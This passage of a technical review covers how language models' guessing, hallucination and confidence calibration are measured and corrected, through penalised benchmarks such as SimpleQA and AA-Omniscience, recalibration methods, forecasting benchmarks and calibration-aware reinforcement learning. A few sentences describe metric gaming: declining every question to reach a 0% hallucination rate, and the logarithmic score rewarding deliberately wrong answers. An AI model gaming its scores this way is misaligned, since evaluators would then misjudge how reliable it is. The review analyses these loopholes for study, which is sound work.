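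The survey covers only the most prominent tests on each leaderboard as of June 2025. HELM contains hundreds of others, and some do reward abstention. For example, one test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, training methods and models by their headline scores, so adding another hallucination benchmark will not outweigh the incentive to guess. The survey shows that this incentive exists but does not measure how much of models' guessing it explains.

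### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president. Its creators suggested a score that penalizes errors, but developers often report plain accuracy instead. Kalai and colleagues used the set to compare two small OpenAI models, first giving them the question alone and then adding an instruction to make a best guess.

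| Model | Prompt | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

Given only the question, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. If a wrong answer loses *L* times the credit that a right answer earns, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8*L* and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8*L*, so GPT-5-mini is ahead once *L* exceeds 0.08. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice for anyone who considers a wrong answer more than about a twelfth as bad as a right answer is good.

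When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini also has the higher accuracy. Its earlier deficit came from withholding answers rather than from knowing less.

The same figures give a rough idea of how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to skip. When told to guess, it attempted another 62% of the questions in the set, but its accuracy rose by only 6 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had been giving.

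### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model cannot adjust its answers to a penalty it has no information about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, which state in the prompt how the evaluator will score right answers, errors and abstentions. They call ordinary questions, which omit this information, "closed rubric".

They tested the idea on all the SimpleQA questions with four frontier models of late 2025. They also tried a simple consistency check to reduce errors, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If the answers agree, the model gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score without the check before each arrow and with the check after it.

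| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and there the check lowers every model's score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

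The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut errors from 28% to 9% of the questions and right answers from 71% to 61%, so about a third of the withheld answers were right. Withholding such answers lowers the score when errors aren't penalized and raises it once the threshold is above a third. For the other three models, roughly 20% to 30% of the withheld answers were right.

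The improvement in the third column, such as Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73, comes from a different procedure. When the model is told that errors carry no penalty, abstaining makes no sense, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two responses instead. The two accuracy columns therefore compare a system that always abstains when its responses disagree with one that does so only if the prompt makes it worthwhile, not the same check under two kinds of scoring.

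The check raised every score in the second column, where the models did not know about the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to favour the check. Telling the models about the penalty helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, all four scored higher when the prompt mentioned it, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

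### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the best-known leaderboard that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy.

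Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt includes an instruction to say when they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. It does not specify how much better, so it reveals only part of the scoring rubric.

A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Three measures follow from these grades:

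Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Accuracy = correct / all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The index applies a penalty of 1 and runs from −100 to 100. It has the same denominator as accuracy, but the hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. With accuracy and the hallucination rate written as fractions, the three are linked by

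Index = 100 × [accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)]

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 4.8.

Scores are now much higher. Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026 with 3,000 questions and renamed the index the "net score". According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, so the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that by November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting led with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by a small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%.

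The model with the best net score, 67, had an accuracy of 79%, which means that about 12% of its responses were wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 57% (12% out of the 21% of questions it did not get right), although rounding could move that rate by several points either way. When it did not answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained.

Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a summary of general capability. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. This penalizes guessing in a headline score, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend, but it can also lower a model's score when the model learns something.

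As a hypothetical example (not from Artificial Analysis), suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. A new version answers those nine correctly and changes nothing else. Its net score rises from 67 to 76, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 100%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model got wrong or declined, and it no longer declines any. The benchmark's contribution to the model's Intelligence Index score falls from 10.0 points to 8.8.

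### GPT-5.5's record accuracy and high hallucination rate

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the original version of the benchmark. Its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly. It answered about 37 of the other 43 (86%) wrongly, and declined or partly answered the remaining six. Wrong answers therefore made up about 37% of all its responses, and its index was about 20 (57 minus 37).

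Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the table until Claude Fable 5 overtook it by seven points (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which puts Gemini's index at 33. With a hallucination rate of 50%, that index implies an accuracy of about 55%. Gemini answered almost as many questions correctly as GPT-5.5 but gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 37.

A hallucination rate mostly measures how readily a model answers when it doesn't know. A model that never abstained and never gave a partial answer would have a rate of 100% whether its accuracy was 10% or 95%. The rate is a poor guide to how many false statements a user will see unless it is reported with the model's accuracy.

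### Choosing a penalty

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an elevator's load limit does more harm than inventing an acronym's meaning, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. A penalty of 1 suits a user who is indifferent between no answer and an answer with a 50% chance of being right. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as coding new features. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5, which would put the threshold at one third.

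The size of the penalty for wrong answers can decide which of two models looks better. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5 on the original benchmark. The newer model had higher accuracy (67.2%, up from 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6%, up from 63.6%). It gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so the index stayed level. Any smaller penalty would have put the newer model ahead, and any larger one would have put the older model ahead, assuming that neither changed its behaviour. If evaluators publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can apply their own penalty.

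Stating the penalty in the prompt makes the test fairer but, as Kalai and colleagues concede, less realistic, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. These open rubrics measure whether a model can adjust to stated stakes. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63% to under 2% after one instruction, so an evaluator who wants to measure what ordinary users will see has to leave the instruction out. Closed questions, which don't state the penalty, could even test whether a model recognises the stakes for itself, but someone would first have to quantify the different harms.

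A model can also get a low hallucination rate by abstaining too often, and one that declines every question has a rate of 0%. On an earlier edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the very small MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate of any model, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy tends to rise with size among open-weight models, so this model most likely knew little and declined nearly every question. The rate doesn't measure how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly.

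The index is harder to exploit in this way, because a model gives up a point each time it withholds a right answer. But a model that declined every question would have scored 0 in 2025, enough for fourth place out of 36. The real model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions. The top score is now 67, and a model that declined everything would no longer rank near the top.

Dividing responses into answers and abstentions also discards useful information. In one example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a model responds that it does not know who devised a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The response counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct and a user would learn more from it than from a plain "I don't know". Benchmarks that ask models to state their confidence can record such partial belief.

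### What one threshold reveals about calibration

If a model follows the penalty rule, each decision to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. This is enough to detect some overconfidence, because a calibrated model that answers only when its confidence is above 0.75 will, allowing for chance, be right more than 75% of the time when it answers. The four frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment did not reach that accuracy. Their scores don't show whether their confidence was too high or they answered even when it was below the threshold. To find out, an evaluator would also have to ask for a confidence number.

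Passing the test proves less, because easy questions can hide a model's overconfidence on hard ones. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of correctly answering each of 90 easy questions and a 30% chance on each of 10 hard ones. If it answers them all, it will get about 92% right, well above a threshold of 75%, even though it should have declined the 10 hard ones.

A single threshold also misses any miscalibration that does not change whether a model answers. Models A and D behave differently only if the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.6 or above 0.9. At a penalty of 1, D gets the same score as B, which is perfectly calibrated but whose confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. C beats all three on accuracy alone. A penalised score therefore mixes accuracy, calibration and discrimination, much as the Brier score does, but at only one confidence threshold.

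Testing the same model at several stated penalties covers more of the scale, and some training rewards average over all thresholds. A penalty of zero is particularly useful because the model then has to answer the questions it would otherwise decline. The evaluator can then compare the model's accuracy on questions it normally answers with its accuracy on those it normally declines, which were 43% and 9% for GPT-5-mini.

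## Correcting confidence after training

A developer can often improve a finished model's confidence numbers without changing the model. Recalibration means fitting a function on questions with known answers and passing every later confidence number through it. If a model gets 70% of its answers right when it states 90% confidence, the function turns 90% into 70%. Recalibration doesn't change the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

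### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling uses the scores that a model computes for each option before it converts them into probabilities. The developer divides every score *z* by the same positive number *T*, the temperature:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If four options have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, dividing them by a temperature of *T* = 2 instead of *T* = 1 lowers the top option's probability from 0.83 to 0.58. The top answer is the same at every temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change which is highest. *T* is usually the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains. Guo and colleagues concluded in 2017 that temperature scaling was the simplest correction for neural networks and often the most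 effective.

A stated confidence comes without scores for the other options, so the developer works with its log odds, logit(*c*) = log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, gives both corrections in this form, where σ converts log odds back into a probability:

Temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(*c*) / *T*)

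Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(*a* × logit(*c*) + *b*)

A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At *T* = 2 the odds become 3 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.75. Platt scaling can also shift all the log odds up or down by *b*.

The shift matters for models that are usually wrong. A confidence above 0.5 has positive log odds, and dividing them by a temperature keeps them positive, so no temperature can move a stated confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If a model always states more than 50% and gets fewer than half its answers right, Shen proves that its expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling will exceed 0.5 minus its accuracy. The problem is smaller when the developer has a probability for every option. With four options, a high temperature can lower the top probability almost to 0.25.

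Isotonic regression replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of the labelled answers at that value, and merges neighbouring values wherever accuracy would otherwise fall as confidence rises. This produces a step function that never decreases. Because the method doesn't assume a fixed formula, it can fit more shapes than Platt scaling, but merging gives the same confidence to answers that originally had different values.

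### Turning D into A

The invented model D is right on 90% of its answers at confidence 1.0 and 30% at confidence 0.6. Isotonic regression therefore maps 1.0 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.3, which turns D into A and lowers the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.15. Accuracy stays at 60% and AUROC at 0.81.

Platt scaling can do the same, but the developer first has to cap confidence below 1.0, for example at 0.99, because the log odds of 1.0 are infinite. With *a* = 0.73 and *b* = −1.14, Platt scaling then maps 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.3. Temperature scaling can't map 0.6 to 0.3, because it never moves a confidence across 0.5.

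No such function can turn B into A, because B gives every answer the same confidence, 0.6, which already matches its accuracy. Shen proves more generally that any strictly increasing function keeps answers in the same order, so a user who accepts only answers above some confidence threshold faces the same tradeoff as before between accepting more answers and making fewer errors.

The example is a little too favourable because it uses the same 100 answers to fit the function and to test it. If D's long-run accuracies were exactly 0.9 and 0.3, a function fitted on 100 other answers would typically miss these values by about 4 and 6 percentage points. Evaluators therefore need separate questions for fitting and testing.

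### Results on language models

Shen tested the three corrections on the stated confidence of eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which uses common misconceptions as wrong options. Shen fitted each correction on 200 questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Original ECE | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
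|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | ARC | 25.5 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 69.2 | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 3 12B | ARC | 89.2 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ARC | 91.8 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

The smallest Gemma model was right about as often as random guessing and stated over 90% confidence on average. Platt scaling removed nearly all of its calibration error, but with an AUROC of 0.516, the corrected confidence is almost as useless for finding errors as B's. The largest Qwen model was well calibrated to begin with, and the corrections made its calibration slightly worse.

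In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was 100, the upper limit of the search. The remaining ECE in those cases was at most 0.03 above Shen's theoretical minimum. Isotonic regression was about as good as Platt scaling on ECE, but it reduced the number of distinct confidence values from an average of 20 to about five.

Shen also looked for confidence thresholds above which a user could accept answers with a statistical guarantee that no more than 20% would be wrong. Only three combinations qualified, and none did at a limit of 10%, partly because there were so few labelled questions. Qwen2.5 14B was wrong on only 8% of the ARC answers it would have kept, but 200 questions were too few to guarantee an error rate below 10%.

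*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression gave ECEs within 0.03 of each other. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) applied the latter two methods to confidence based on token probabilities in five open models answering mathematics questions. Both methods substantially reduced calibration error on questions like those used for fitting, and isotonic regression often needed only 50 labelled examples.

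Recalibration can make seemingly worthless forecasts useful. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), language models predicted whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. A DeepSeek model answered exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of the trials and got a Brier score of 0.223, worse than the 0.193 of a constant forecast based on past trials. Platt scaling lowered the model's score to 0.148. Its original predictions were informative, but its mistakes had greatly worsened the score because its probabilities were so extreme.

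### When the questions change

A recalibration function records how confidence and accuracy were related on the questions used to fit it. If D answered harder questions with the same confidences of 1.0 and 0.6, but now got 70% and 10% right, the function would still return 0.9 and 0.3. D would again be overconfident, by 0.2 in each group.

The best correction can differ greatly between two sets of questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shen found that the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated confidence of 90% would become 91% with the first and 56% with the second. Ma and colleagues found that correction functions often transferred well in one direction but not the other, both between datasets and between models. A developer who switches to a new model therefore can't assume the old function still works.

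A few labels from a new domain can greatly improve calibration. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a separate estimator that predicts whether a closed model's answers are right. On subjects left out of its training, the estimator had an ECE of 0.271. Platt scaling with about 100 labelled examples from each new subject lowered the ECE to 0.050. However, the estimator was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar subjects, and recalibration did not fix this.

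Labels may be unavailable, for instance when only an expert can check the answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) replaces them with agreement between a model's own answers. One version, based on token probabilities, was well calibrated on familiar questions but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another.

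A single function also fails when a model is underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others. If B gets 90% of its easy questions and 30% of its hard ones right, raising or lowering its confidence of 0.6 helps on one kind and hurts on the other. If the developer knows which questions are easy, separate functions can map 0.6 to 0.9 for easy questions and to 0.3 for hard ones. This turns B into A and raises its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.81, because it adds information about difficulty that B's confidence did not contain.

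The calibrator in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) likewise does more than rescale forecasts, since it is trained on human forecasts as well as outcomes. It reduced the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.125 and raised their AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. A strictly increasing function of the original forecast could have improved the Brier score but not the AUROC.

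Closed models are also harder to recalibrate when they don't expose token probabilities, because a developer has to use stated confidence, agreement between samples or an outside estimator's predictions instead. If a model states 95% confidence for nearly every answer, those statements provide little information for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, as with B.

### Recalibrating forecasts of future events

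Forecasting is a good test of recalibration, because the developer can fit the function on past events and wait for new ones. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions from prediction markets and questions generated from databases, such as whether a share price will rise. According to Epoch AI, it adds new questions continually and adjusts scores for difficulty. The basic score is the Brier Index:

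Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. The researchers found that language models hedge, for example by forecasting 0.6 when 0.85 would be justified. This is the opposite of the overconfidence that models often show when answering questions. The researchers therefore used Platt scaling to push forecasts away from 0.5. With *a* = √3 and *b* = 0, 0.6 becomes 0.67 and 0.8 becomes 0.92.

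The paper compared this fixed correction with functions fitted on the same ForecastBench questions and with functions fitted on an older set of forecasting questions. For the functions fitted on ForecastBench, it tested each question with a function fitted on the others. The uncorrected Brier score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Same benchmark | Older questions | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
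| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 | 0.1076 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 | – |

When fitted on one question set and applied to another, Platt scaling kept about half of its benefit and isotonic regression kept almost none. The fixed correction, which needed no labels from either set, did nearly as well as the best fitted one. It can still do harm because it makes forecasts on the wrong side of 0.5 more extreme.

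In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy tested whether questions from different sources need different corrections. (He is not the Murphy of the Brier score decomposition.) He compared one Platt function for all questions with a version in which *b* could vary by source. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the forecasts, either answering directly or working as an agent that searched the web and updated its estimate. In both cases, it also received market prices and historical base rates.

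| System | Uncorrected | One function | Adjusted for each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3 | 65.1 | 68.0 |
| Agent | 73.4 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The figures are Brier Indexes, so higher is better. Adjusting for each source clearly improved the direct answers, mostly by correcting errors that the base rates had caused on the database questions. Neither correction had a statistically significant effect on the agent's overall score, because the agent's better evidence had left little for recalibration to fix.

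Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. On the April 2026 ForecastBench leaderboard, which Murphy reproduces, their median forecast had a difficulty-adjusted score of 70.9, against 67.9 for the best AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the humans answered a different set of questions in mid-2024, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty.

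### Calibration and resolution in AI forecasts

Like the Brier score, the Brier Index combines calibration and discrimination, so *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also reports ECE. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) splits AI forecasters' Brier scores into calibration and refinement, its term for discrimination. The better models tended to do better on both, so better calibration alone did not explain their advantage.

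*Foresight Arena* (2026) applies the same split to an AI agent's advantage over market prices. An agent can beat the market by sorting events better, by giving probabilities closer to the observed frequencies, or by doing both.

Comparing Brier scores before and after recalibration also roughly separates calibration error from other error. Platt scaling fitted on the same benchmark lowered the Bridgewater system's Brier score by 6%, but lowered DeepSeek's score on the cancer trials by 34%. Removing most of the remaining error in both cases would require better information or better use of it.

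### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide forecasting error differently. Their BIN model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity *Z*\*, the sum of all relevant signals, is above zero. The forecaster perceives a distorted version, *Z*, and mistakes it for an accurate one. *Z*\* has a variance of 1, and the model defines

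Bias = mean(*Z*) − mean(*Z*\*)

Information = covariance(*Z*, *Z*\*)

Noise = variance(*Z*) − covariance(*Z*, *Z*\*)

In their example, forecasters predict whether two coin tosses will both be heads. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads, and this variation is information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased, because forecasts of 0 or 0.6 are too high on average. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also says 0 or 0.5, but that variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

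The researchers applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The table compares forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. The last three columns give the model's estimate of how much each change reduced the first group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
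| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The training in probabilistic reasoning was meant to reduce biases, but nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise. Lower noise also accounted for the largest part of the superforecasters' advantage. The tournament selected superforecasters for their past results, so comparing them with other forecasters does not show how the same treatment would affect other people.

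Bias in this model is narrower than miscalibration because it covers only probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Overconfidence counts as noise. Recalibration can correct forecasts that noise has made too extreme, but it cannot restore their correct order if noise has scrambled it. According to a formula in the paper, an ideal correction makes a forecaster with information *γ* and noise *δ* equivalent to a noiseless one with information *γ*²/(*γ* + *δ*). For the untrained individuals in the last row, *γ* was 0.32 and *δ* was 1.02, so only 0.08 of information would remain. Superforecasters, with *γ* of 0.60 and *δ* of 0.28, would keep 0.41.

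Averaging can remove noise that recalibration can't. A follow-up paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), found that simple averages of people's forecasts improve accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. The AI systems from Bridgewater and Murphy also average several independent forecasts before recalibrating.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied the BIN model to AI, with help from Satopää and Tetlock, two of the model's creators. The researchers trained copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on past news events, using a different proper scoring rule as the reward for each copy, and tested them on 965 other questions. Training with the Brier score and with the logarithmic score lowered the Brier score almost equally, from 0.186 to 0.165. According to the BIN model, the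 improvement from Brier training came mainly from information, while the improvement from logarithmic training owed much more to lower noise. The copy trained with the Brier score had the higher AUROC (0.751 against 0.741), and the one trained with the logarithmic score had the lower ECE (0.043 against 0.057). The difference in information and noise held across three repeated training runs, but the small differences in overall performance varied from run to run.

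### Training for discrimination first

Developers may not need to worry about miscalibration during training if recalibration can easily remove it at the end. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues propose to "refine, then calibrate" in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025). Developers commonly save a model after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the lowest loss on separate validation data. That loss combines miscalibration with refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after ideal recalibration.

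Suppose an early version has a Brier score of 0.19, of which 0.01 is miscalibration. A later version, model D, scores 0.20, of which 0.05 is miscalibration. The usual rule keeps the early version. But after ideal recalibration, the early version would score 0.18 and D would score 0.15. Berta and colleagues would therefore recalibrate each version on the validation data before comparing them, and keep D.

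In one experiment, the two kinds of error reached their minimums at different points in an image classifier's training. The version with the lowest total loss was a compromise that minimized neither error. A later version had a higher loss than that version before temperature scaling but a lower loss after it.

A simple linear classifier shows why one of the two errors can change without the other. The direction of its weights determines how well it distinguishes the classes, and their length determines how extreme its probabilities are. Temperature scaling changes only the length. Berta and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, each error is lowest at a different amount of regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

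The proposal was tested with two image classifiers on three datasets, with ten training runs for each combination. Choosing the model version by its loss after temperature scaling gave a lower final loss more consistently than choosing by ordinary loss or accuracy. The tests also covered three types of model on 196 tabular datasets. The method helped in most cases on the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller datasets were noisier.

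These experiments did not include language models, although Berta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ranjan and colleagues that found gains from a similar selection rule when training language models to follow instructions. The approach also relies on validation questions that resemble the ones the model will be used on. If they differ, the final correction can fail in the same way as any other recalibration.

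## Training for accuracy and calibration together

A developer can train a model to state its confidence while it learns to answer, instead of correcting its confidence after training. This can improve discrimination, which simply rescaling the confidence scores cannot do, but it may reduce accuracy. Researchers disagree about how much. When two teams applied the same method to the same 8-billion-parameter model, one measured a loss of ten percentage points and the other a gain of one.

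### Why ordinary training leaves models overconfident

Most reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each problem several times, and a checker gives every attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

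Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A wrong attempt gets −0.58 whether the model stated 20% confidence or 100%. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, nothing in this reward specifically discourages confident errors.

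The reward does act on the probabilities of the answers themselves. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. If it gives its first choice with frequency *s*, its expected reward is

0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) = 0.4 + 0.2*s*

This is highest when *s* is 1, so the best policy is to give the first choice every time. Repeated samples will then always agree, and the answer's probability will be close to 1, although the model is right only 60% of the time.

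In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that optimal training puts all the probability on a single correct response. (This is not the Ma of the recalibration study in the previous section.) But their proof shows that any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward, so this collapse is possible but not inevitable when a question has many correct solutions. Real models may stop well short of it. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) took three samples per case from a model trained with RLVR on medical diagnosis, and 62% of the answers in a set were distinct, compared with the 33% that complete collapse would have given.

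Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without its extended thinking mode, on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Its average confidence on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This confidence was most likely measured from token probabilities rather than from the number the model writes, because the overconfidence scores reported with it match the paper's token-probability results. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained the same model on the same problems. Its average stated confidence was already 0.98 before training, so it had almost no room to rise, and it was 0.97 afterwards.

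In Ma and colleagues' results, calibration on mathematics improved by the usual measure, with the ECE of stated confidence falling from 0.435 to 0.372. ECE fell because accuracy rose from 46% to 57% while the model stayed highly confident. Discrimination got worse, with AUROC dropping from 0.609 to 0.532.

Harm to calibration is easier to see when training doesn't raise accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and tested it on six unrelated question sets. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

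### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence *q*. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

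It may seem that a model could do well under this rule by giving answers it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0. To see why it can't, suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. Its expected correctness is *p*, and its expected squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), by the same algebra as for the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

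For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. If a model gives one year a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, its expected reward is 0.25 for answering with the first and 0.09 for the second. A deliberately wrong answer gets at most 0.

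Damani and colleagues prove the same result for other proper scores with bounded penalties. The logarithmic score's penalty is unbounded, and the score can reward a model for deliberately answering wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies which reward schemes avoid this.

RLCR also changes how much accuracy matters from question to question. At a stated confidence of *q*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*², a difference of 2*q*. Under ordinary RLVR, the difference is always 1. RLCR therefore rewards accuracy more strongly than RLVR when the model's stated confidence is above 0.5, and very weakly when it is near zero. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can offset this, but Damani and colleagues left that division out.

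### Results with RLCR

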